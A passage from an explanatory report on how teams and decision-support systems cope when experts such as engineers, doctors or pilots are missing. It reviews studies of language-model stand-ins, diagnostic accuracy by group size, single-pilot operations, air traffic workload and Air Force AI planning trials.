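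In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions made by software aligned to resemble them closely, software set to differ from them, and an unadjusted baseline. Participants trusted software more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only 0.22 with one attribute and 0.23 with several, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate to either the aligned software or the baseline, they chose the aligned software 85% of the time.

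The results concern trust and delegation, so they don't show that aligned software makes better decisions. The case of an absent officer also differs from the study, in which participants judged software that resembled themselves. Software standing in for a missing commander has to win the trust of a successor, who may trust software that resembles them but distrust a faithful copy of the commander.

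McVay and colleagues list "emergency back-up" as a possible use. Kitware, a contractor, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the second phase began in April 2025, aims at "human-off-the-loop" delegation and adds cybersecurity. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trials in October 2025. Medics decided whether to delegate to another "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, does not give the results or the number of participants.

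### Language models as substitutes

With a language model, a developer can skip the training and put a person's record into the prompt. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested such "twins", built from rich data about individuals. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, their average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. If people's true answers were spread evenly along a scale, always predicting the midpoint would score 0.75, so the twins' accuracy is little evidence by itself that they can predict a person's answers. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was 0.197, and using the full records did not significantly improve accuracy over using demographic details alone.

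*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from personality questionnaires. Low average error didn't show that a model reflected the individual, because many models stayed close to how people usually score. GPT-4, now an old model, was the most convincing exception, but only within limits. This weakness matters a great deal when a model stands in for a specialist, because specialists are most useful when their answer differs from everyone else's.

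Other researchers ask whether a model can replace a typical annotator, which is easier than imitating a named person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, remove one annotator at a time and check whether the model or the removed annotator agrees better with the rest. The model passes if, after an allowance for its lower cost, it wins against at least half of the annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt.

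*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people answer every item. The test repeatedly draws three human answers per item, swaps one for the model's and measures how much agreement changes. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall to 0.56.

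The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, and with each model's best prompt they passed in 95. Results varied widely by task. On one set of texts, all eleven models passed. On a dataset about loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90, but it fell to 0.61 when even the best model's answers replaced one person's. One image collection had independent correct answers, which allowed a check on the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

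A pass means that the model can replace one typical member of a panel, but not that it can replace the only engineer. Omar and colleagues note that a model can pass even when its answers differ from those of a smaller group, and they suggest testing each group separately. This requires at least three answers per item from every group, which a staff with one engineer can't supply. Both tests also have to take place while enough people are still available.

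### Habits, observations and approval

A stand-in model carries over the engineer's habits, such as distrusting bridges of a certain age, but it can't supply an observation the engineer would have made today. If a flood damaged the bridge last night, the engineer might notice a crack, while the stand-in would predict approval based on last year's answers. The model can use new evidence, such as a photograph from a driver, if somebody knows what to photograph. A record of the questions the engineer used to ask may therefore be more useful than a prediction of the answer.

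The stand-in may also make the same mistakes as the system, especially if both run on the same language model. One remedy is to build them from different data and compare them on past cases with known outcomes. If the system was wrong on 25 cases and the stand-in made the same mistake on 20 of them, the stand-in could have flagged only the other five.

A stand-in can also look accurate while missing the answers that matter. In every 1,000 plans, 50 are unlawful, and a legal officer who spots 90% of those and never objects to a lawful plan will object to 45 and approve 955. A stand-in that always predicts approval would match the officer 95.5% of the time and let through every unlawful plan. The system should therefore measure how many of the officer's objections the stand-in predicts, as well as how often the two agree.

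Even a perfect prediction that an officer would approve a plan doesn't authorise it, because the right to approve belongs to the officer. The best solution is for officers to authorise a stand-in beforehand. The legal officer might, for example, authorise it for the next twelve hours to clear routine resupply plans on roads already reviewed. The stand-in would then be applying the officer's instruction, which is where its authority comes from.

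*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives a reason to keep such permissions narrow. It argues that delegation should depend on how well an agent's values match the person's, how accurate its beliefs are and which actions are open to it. Letting an agent handle any problem requires almost perfectly matched values and complete trust in its beliefs, which is rare. Clearing one type of plan for twelve hours requires a much weaker match and less trust.

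If its 71% accuracy still holds for today's cases, the stand-in is more reliable than a watch officer who is still available and is right 60% of the time. But with a weight of 0.90 against a combined 0.81, it would also overrule two watch officers who agree and can see the road. It is safer to show its prediction separately, labelled as a prediction, and leave it out of the vote unless recent checks support its weight.

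### Correcting many predictions with a few real answers

If the engineer can still answer a few questions, prediction-powered inference can use them to correct a large number of predictions. The method estimates an average:

estimate = average prediction + average of (real answer − prediction) on the checked cases.

Suppose a staff wants to know what share of 1,000 planned bridge crossings the engineer would approve, and the stand-in predicts 70%. The engineer is briefly in radio contact and judges another 50 crossings of the same kind, chosen at random. The stand-in predicted that the engineer would approve 36 of these, but the engineer approves only 31. The stand-in overestimated approval by 10 percentage points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 1,000 crossings is 60%.

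If the engineer and the stand-in disagreed on nine of the 50 crossings, the corrected estimate has a typical error of about 6.0 points, compared with 6.9 points for the 50 real answers alone. Matching the corrected estimate with real answers alone would take about 65 of them. Better predictions save more human answers. In five tests in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), between 129 and 185 human labels combined with predictions were as precise as about 300 human labels alone.

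The correction is essential. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the range calculated from uncorrected predictions missed the true value. *PERRY* (2025) explains that the correction removes the bias even when the model is wrong, and that good predictions make the estimate more precise. *PPI++* (2023) adjusts how much the estimate relies on the predictions, and reports that this is "essentially never worse" than using the real answers alone.

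The real answers must come from a representative sample. If the engineer answers only the most worrying questions, the correction will be wrong for routine crossings. The stand-in also shouldn't be trained on the answers used to check it. Without a ready-made model, the standard method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) used half the real answers for training, although the paper's own method uses them more efficiently.

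Prediction-powered inference is good for checking whether a stand-in has become too lenient, or for estimating how many of next week's plans will need changes. The staff can't use it to determine whether tonight's bridge will hold, because it corrects the average rather than individual cases. If the engineer has only one minute of radio time, the staff would do better to ask about the bridge.

### Act, wait or find another way

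Without the engineer, the system might still be able to wait, contact an expert elsewhere, take a step it can undo, follow a standing rule or refuse to go ahead. Comparing these options requires estimating the harm that a mistake or a delay would cause.

Suppose the two watch officers agree on a route and the system estimates a 70% chance that they are right. Choosing the worse route means a loss of 10 units, so acting now has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. Waiting for the engineer would raise the average chance of a right choice to 92%, but the delay adds a loss of 2. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.08 × 10 + 2 = 2.8, so the system should recommend waiting.

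| Option | Chance of choosing the better route | Expected cost of a mistake | Cost of delay or contact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 70% | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Wait for the engineer | 92% | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Wait, with a slightly costlier delay | 92% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Radio an engineer elsewhere | 80% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Drive the road that both routes share while waiting | 92% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

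Raising the penalty for delay from 2 to 2.3 makes acting now better than waiting. The two options are equally good when that penalty is 2.2, which is the gain in confidence (0.22) multiplied by the penalty for a mistake (10). If the penalty for a mistake were only 5, waiting would be worth at most 1.1.

The calculation assumes that the engineer will answer. If there is only an 80% chance of an answer before the convoy has to leave, waiting costs 2 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.24, which is worse than acting at once. With a delay cost of 2, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer is above about 91%. A system that has lost contact with someone therefore needs to estimate when contact will return, which may be harder than estimating the costs.

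It also needs accurate confidence figures. Suppose an untested stand-in agrees with the watch officers and raises the system's confidence to 85%, although the true chance is still 70%. The expected loss from acting now appears to be 1.5. If a delay adds a loss of 1, the expected loss from waiting is 1.8, so the system recommends acting, even though the true expected loss from acting is 3.

An engineer elsewhere may know less about the local bridge but be able to reply at once. If the radio link is poor, the system should send one short question, such as "Can a bridge of this type carry a twenty-tonne truck?", instead of the whole plan.

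Waiting for an expert causes less delay if the system can take reversible steps in the meantime. If both routes start on the same road, the convoy can leave on time and choose at the fork. To make sure this step is reversible, the system has to check that the trucks can turn round and that stopping at the fork wouldn't put them in danger.

The engineer can write a standing rule in advance for others to follow when no engineer is available. For example, the rule might bar trucks over ten tonnes from any bridge that nobody has inspected that month. Unlike a stand-in's prediction, the rule is the engineer's own decision, and anyone can read it. But it can't allow for cases the engineer didn't foresee, so the staff need to know who may grant an exception.

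The system should refuse to act when an action needs an approval that nobody available can give. But refusing isn't always safe. For example, a convoy that stays put may leave another unit without ammunition. If the commander has the authority to go ahead, the system can decline to recommend a route but should still report the evidence it has.

### Noticing that expertise is missing

None of these options helps if the system doesn't notice the gap, which the remaining officers' answers won't reveal.

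The simplest safeguard is to list the expertise each kind of decision needs and check that list against who is available. The system should apply the list to the contents of a plan, not just to the wording of the question. For example, "Which route is faster?" doesn't mention engineering, but if one route crosses an old bridge, the plan needs an engineer.

A more flexible check estimates, for each case, how likely the available people are to get it right and how likely the full staff would be. If the figures are 60% and 90%, important expertise is missing and may be worth waiting for. If they are 60% and 62%, the question is hard for everyone, and waiting for a colleague would gain little. To make this comparison, the system has to keep the records of people who have left.

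Ramgolam and colleagues' model could supply part of the estimate, since it predicts whether a given person would be right on a given case. But in their tests, the systems sometimes relied on operators who didn't know the answer, even though the operators were simulated and perfectly consistent. When the operators knew only two of the ten kinds of object, an ideal system would have ignored them whenever its own classifier was better, and so would never have done worse than the classifier alone. The two versions that adapted to each operator did 0.9 and 3.6 percentage points worse, and a version that didn't adapt did 11.8 points worse.

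Such estimates are least reliable for kinds of cases that nobody on the staff has seen, because the system has no past answers to learn from. It should flag any case that resembles nothing in its records, even if everyone present is confident. A busy staff will learn to ignore the flags if there are too many, so the system also has to track how often a flagged case needed someone who was away.

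## What happens in practice when a crew or staff shrinks?

Researchers have used simulated operators to test most methods for combining feedback. Evidence about real people in smaller groups can come from doctors who diagnose the same case, pilots who fly part of a route alone and air traffic controllers who cover two positions at once. Most of them weren't using a system that learns from feedback, but their results show how much performance can suffer when a colleague is missing.

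### Diagnosis by groups of one to nine

The Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx) is an online platform where doctors and medical students solve written cases. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, used it to measure accuracy by group size. For 1,572 cases, they drew random groups from the 2,069 people who had solved them independently.

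Each person had given a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The researchers gave one point to each first diagnosis, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on, then added up each diagnosis's points across the group. A person or group counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among their top three.

| People in the group | Accuracy | Points lost since the row above |
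|---|---|---|
| 9 | 85.6% | |
| 5 | 80.3% | 5.3 |
| 2 | 75.0% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 62.5% | 12.5 |

The loss from going from nine people to five is about the same as from five to two. The loss from going from two to one is more than twice as large as either.

Adding a second person produces a large gain here, although a less reliable colleague's vote added no accuracy in the earlier result, because the pair submits a list. Under this scoring rule, both members' first choices always reach the top three, so the pair is correct whenever either of them ranked the right diagnosis first. If each person could name only one diagnosis and the pair had to settle on one, they would on average be no more accurate than one person. A list therefore helps when people can act on several answers, as a doctor can by ordering tests for three diseases, but not when they must choose one, such as a route for a convoy.

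Larger groups don't depend on the list in this way. When each person gave one diagnosis and the group could give only one, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points.

The study also compared specialists with groups from outside their field. Specialists working alone on cases in their own specialty were right 66.3% of the time, while pairs of non-specialists were right 77.7% of the time. This suggests that two non-specialists can more than make up for a missing specialist. However, the specialists had very little advantage over individual non-specialists, who scored 63.9%, and the study had too few such cases to distinguish the two scores. Everyone also read the same written case, with the key findings already in it, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of losing the only engineer able to inspect the bridge.

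The researchers assembled these groups afterwards from answers already on file, so nobody actually left one. Later work on group size has used the same approach. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* formed every possible group of up to ten people for each of 1,333 cases, and *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) simulated groups of general practitioners. Such studies are good at measuring what another independent opinion adds, but they can't measure the disruption when a colleague leaves halfway through a case or the extra work for those who stay.

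### Can a language model make up for missing doctors?

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined doctors' ranked lists of diagnoses for 2,133 Human Dx cases with lists from five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. Each model had its own weight, based on its accuracy on a separate set of cases. All the doctors shared one weight, because many had solved too few cases for individual weights.

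Replacing one doctor in a group with either of the two best models improved the group's diagnoses. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, usually helped a little when added to a group of doctors.

The models helped because they and the doctors tended to miss different cases. A single doctor left the right diagnosis off the list in 49% of cases, and a group of five doctors did so in 22%. Losing four doctors therefore raises the share of misses by 27 percentage points. The best model named the right diagnosis in 51% of the cases that a single doctor missed and in 32% of those that five doctors missed. If the staff could keep every diagnosis that either the doctors or the model had listed, the shares of misses would be

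one doctor and the model: 0.49 × (1 − 0.51) = 24%,

five doctors and the model: 0.22 × (1 − 0.32) = 15%.

With the model, losing four doctors would mean a drop of about 9 points instead of 27, and one doctor would nearly match five working without it. This calculation somewhat favors the model, because keeping both lists allows up to ten diagnoses, while the researchers' combined lists held only five. It still suggests that, on written cases, a good model can make up for much of the loss.

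Doctors could still catch some of the models' mistakes. When a model missed the right diagnosis, a single doctor named it in 30% to 38% of cases and a group of five in 55% to 65%. The models agreed with one another more than with doctors, especially when they were wrong, so a second model is a weaker safeguard against the first one's mistakes than a doctor is.

Zöller and colleagues warn that their gains are probably an upper bound for clinical practice. An expert panel selected the cases and may have excluded very easy and very hard ones. The models also received a finished description of the patient, whereas a lone doctor has to examine the patient and decide what to write down.

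### When the last doctor sees the model's answer

In that study, the doctors and models answered separately, and a formula combined their answers. A lone doctor in a hospital is more likely to read the model's answer before deciding, which can waste much of the benefit.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 doctors to work with or without a language model. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

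More recent results are better. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it after AI advice 35.4% to 47.2% of the time, depending on the doctor. But doctors also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

Whether advice helps depends on how often it leads a doctor to correct mistakes, how often it leads the doctor to abandon correct diagnoses, and how accurate the doctor was beforehand. Suppose a doctor is right 60% of the time before seeing the advice and corrects 40% of mistakes afterward. This adds 0.4 × 40 = 16 percentage points to the doctor's accuracy. The gain disappears if the advice also leads the doctor to abandon about 27% of correct diagnoses. A better doctor has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct diagnoses to lose, so the same advice could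 make that doctor less accurate.

Recording the doctor's answer before showing the model's is therefore safer. The system can then combine two separate answers and detect where they disagree. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking another doctor only when the first disagrees with the models or is unsure. This would suit a ward with one doctor present and another on call.

### One pilot at the controls

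Airlines in Europe must fly large passenger aircraft with two pilots. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, which would allow smaller crews on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into whether this could be as safe as current practice.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, conclude that an equivalent level of safety cannot currently be demonstrated. They wrote as contractors, and the report's disclaimer distinguishes their views from EASA's. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) attributes the same conclusion to EASA itself and adds that the agency needs more research and new technology before it can recommend a change.

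One reason is that a pilot who falls ill may not notice or be able to call for help. Rutten and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect subtle incapacitation. Current sensors are less reliable than a colleague. If a cabin attendant looked in every 15 minutes instead, a pilot could be incapacitated for almost that long before anyone noticed.

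Waking the other pilot doesn't immediately restore a full crew, because sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot typically has only 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask before losing the ability to act.

A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check their decisions. Rutten and colleagues expect software to take over some predictable checks, but they found no technical or procedural substitute for the second pilot's cross-check as a whole. Manufacturers hadn't given them details of all the planned systems, so their conclusion is limited to the evidence available in 2025 and doesn't rule out a substitute in a future design.

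### Two experiments that took a pilot away

In Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, the pilot in command left an Airbus A350 simulator during a flight. The remaining pilot then had to deal with either a sick passenger whose condition worsened or two hydraulic failures. Pressing a call button brought the pilot in command back about two minutes later. To imitate sleep inertia, the returning pilot could not act or join in decisions during a 15-minute recovery period.

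The final report describes a pilot who, while alone, made a mistake in choosing an airport for the medical emergency. The crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. In the same scenario, pilots who called for help early had a lower workload than those who waited. Most crews found the 15-minute rule hard to follow, and some considered it unrealistic, especially when the returning pilot was in command.

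A system that lists people only as present or absent would miss this recovery period, so it needs at least one more state for someone who has returned but isn't yet fit to decide. The system could also prompt a lone operator to call for help while the workload is still manageable, because an operator who waits has to brief a colleague during the emergency.

The results only indicate possible problems. The pilots knew that their rest period would end early, and nobody slept. One pilot left in both scenarios, so there were no comparison flights with both pilots present throughout. The researchers say there were too few participants to draw statistical conclusions.

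In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) let the resting pilots sleep in an A320 simulator. Five crews took part, and none knew beforehand that the rest might end early. In three crews, an airport closure ended the rest after 67 minutes, and an engine fire followed three minutes later. In the other two, the rest lasted the planned two and a half hours, and the fire came 40 minutes after the rest ended.

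The two groups took about the same time to complete the fire procedures. But one of the three pilots woken early judged himself unfit to act, so his colleague completed all the steps alone and reported that this took more effort. The researchers had planned for ten crews to fly both versions but had trouble recruiting pilots. With three crews in one group and two in the other, the similar times are very weak evidence that waking a pilot early does no harm.

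The pilots who stayed at the controls were also more tired and bored while alone than before or after. They had arrived at three in the morning, which probably made the tiredness worse. A system that gives the remaining operator's feedback the same weight as before a colleague left may therefore overestimate that person's reliability.

### One controller, two positions

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people (US National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). One controller was working both the local control and helicopter control positions at the time, according to the analysis the NTSB (2026) gave a congressional committee.

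The NTSB lists the high workload of the combined positions among the causes. This workload and the lack of a process for assessing risks as they arose reduced the tower team's performance and its awareness of the situation.

Many other things had gone wrong too. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* explains that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and failed to act on repeated warnings. The system relied heavily on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. A blocked radio transmission kept the helicopter crew from hearing part of a message. Investigators think the crew was looking at a different aircraft when it reported seeing the jet, according to a CNN report republished by KION.

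According to the same report, the NTSB considered the tower adequately staffed and said that staffing levels alone did not cause the crash. This is compatible with its finding about workload, because a tower can have enough people on duty while one of them does two jobs.

A simple queueing model shows why combining two manageable jobs can cause trouble. If messages arrive at random and take varying lengths of time to handle, the average wait before the controller starts on a message is

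average handling time × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of time for which the controller is busy. Suppose each position keeps a controller busy 40% of the time and a message takes 15 seconds on average. With two controllers, a message waits about 10 seconds. If one controller takes both positions, that person is busy 80% of the time and the average wait rises to 60 seconds. The work has doubled, but the delay is six times as long.

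These figures are invented, and one accident can't show how much combining the positions raised the risk. To measure that, researchers would have to compare combined and separate positions over many periods with similar traffic. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Soper (2026) also notes that this tower was responsible for far more airspace than towers at similar airports, so a staffing rule that works elsewhere might not work there.

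In another presentation from the same board meeting, the NTSB points out that supervisors had no guidance or tool for identifying and prioritising risks in real time, and proposes a recommendation to the FAA. For a shrinking military staff, such a tool could forecast the combined workload before one officer takes over another's duties, and predict when the staff will need to separate those duties again.

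### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has compared people with planning software in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second, in August 2025, machines produced recommendations in under 10 seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The U.S. Department of War reports that software from each of two companies produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par with human performance".

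The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, director of the team in charge, on the third experiment. He said machines produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable.

These are officials' accounts of initial results, and the comparison favours the machines because it sets the best system's 97% against people's typical performance. A fair comparison would set the best system against the best human team, or the average system against the average team.

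Some of the claims also describe potential improvements. The measured share of valid recommendations was 70%, and the Department of War reports that one change to an algorithm "would have raised" it to more than 90%. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the press release's enthusiasm with a more cautious assessment by an official who stressed that a human still has to decide whether an action is right.

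None of these figures comes from comparing a full team with the same team after people have left, so they don't show how many officers a headquarters can do without. Generating plans faster may even shift the shortage of staff time from writing plans to checking them. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If an officer needs one minute to check each solution, checking all 300 takes five hours. At 70% validity, about 90 of them would be invalid. Software for a small staff should therefore filter its own output and show a few plans that differ in important ways.

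### How to test a system by removing people

Suppose the convoy staff and their planning system make a series of decisions in a simulator, where the experimenters know which route is better. Partway through, the experimenters cut the engineer's connection without warning. In other runs they remove the logistics officer, or the engineer and then the intelligence officer. They also need runs in which nobody leaves, because practice and tiredness also change performance during a session.

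The lack of warning matters because people who expect to leave can pass on what they know. Adding some runs with five minutes' notice would show how much a handover helps. The experimenters should also bring some people back, to see whether the system relies on their feedback too soon after an absence. In a few cases the system should recommend the worse route on purpose, to test whether the remaining staff still catch its mistakes.

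For every remaining team, the experimenters should plot the share of correct decisions, how well stated confidence matches accuracy, the time per decision and the workload. They can measure workload as the cockpit researchers did, with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about effort, time pressure and frustration. The plots should show who remains as well as how many.

They also need to compare the smaller team's accuracy with that of a remaining member alone and the system alone. Suppose the intelligence officer leaves and the remaining team, using its system, is right 74% of the time. If the engineer alone would have been right 80% of the time and the system alone 77%, the team is missing expertise and also combining its answers badly, because following either the engineer or the system would have been better.

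The experimenters should use answers to earlier questions to identify the best remaining person. If five people are each right 70% of the time and answer 20 questions, the top score will average about 82% through luck alone. Choosing the best person from the test results would therefore set an unfairly high standard for the team.

Testing every possible staff this way would take too long. Five people can form 31 teams and can leave in 120 orders. Each team would have to make about 200 decisions to give experimenters a good chance of telling 80% accuracy from 90%, or about 6,200 decisions for all 31 teams. It is faster to have everyone answer the same questions separately, then replay the answers through the system with different people missing, as the diagnostic studies did. Experimenters can then run live tests on the few departures that do the most damage. Live tests are still essential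 because replayed answers can't show confusion, delay or overwork.

The table shows how much of such a test the studies and experiments have covered.

| Evidence | Change in the number of people | Measurements | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues (2019) | Groups of one to nine, formed afterwards | Accuracy | Average individual, lone specialist |
| Zöller and colleagues | Groups of up to five doctors, formed afterwards | Accuracy | Average doctor, models alone |
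| A350 trial by Rutten and colleagues | Pilot in command left and returned during the flight | Workload, awareness of the situation, decisions | No matching flight with both pilots throughout |
| A320 trial by Rutten and colleagues | One pilot slept, then returned with or without warning | Speed, completion of tasks, workload, fatigue | Crews whose rest ended as planned |
| DASH figures from the U.S. Air Force | No comparison of team sizes | Speed, share of viable plans | People against machines |

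The diagnostic studies report accuracy, and the cockpit trials cover live crew departures and workload. No row covers calibration, which determines whether the last person on duty knows when to doubt the system. Researchers could study it without a new experiment by converting each group's points in the Human Dx records into a stated probability, then checking calibration separately for groups of nine, five, two and one.
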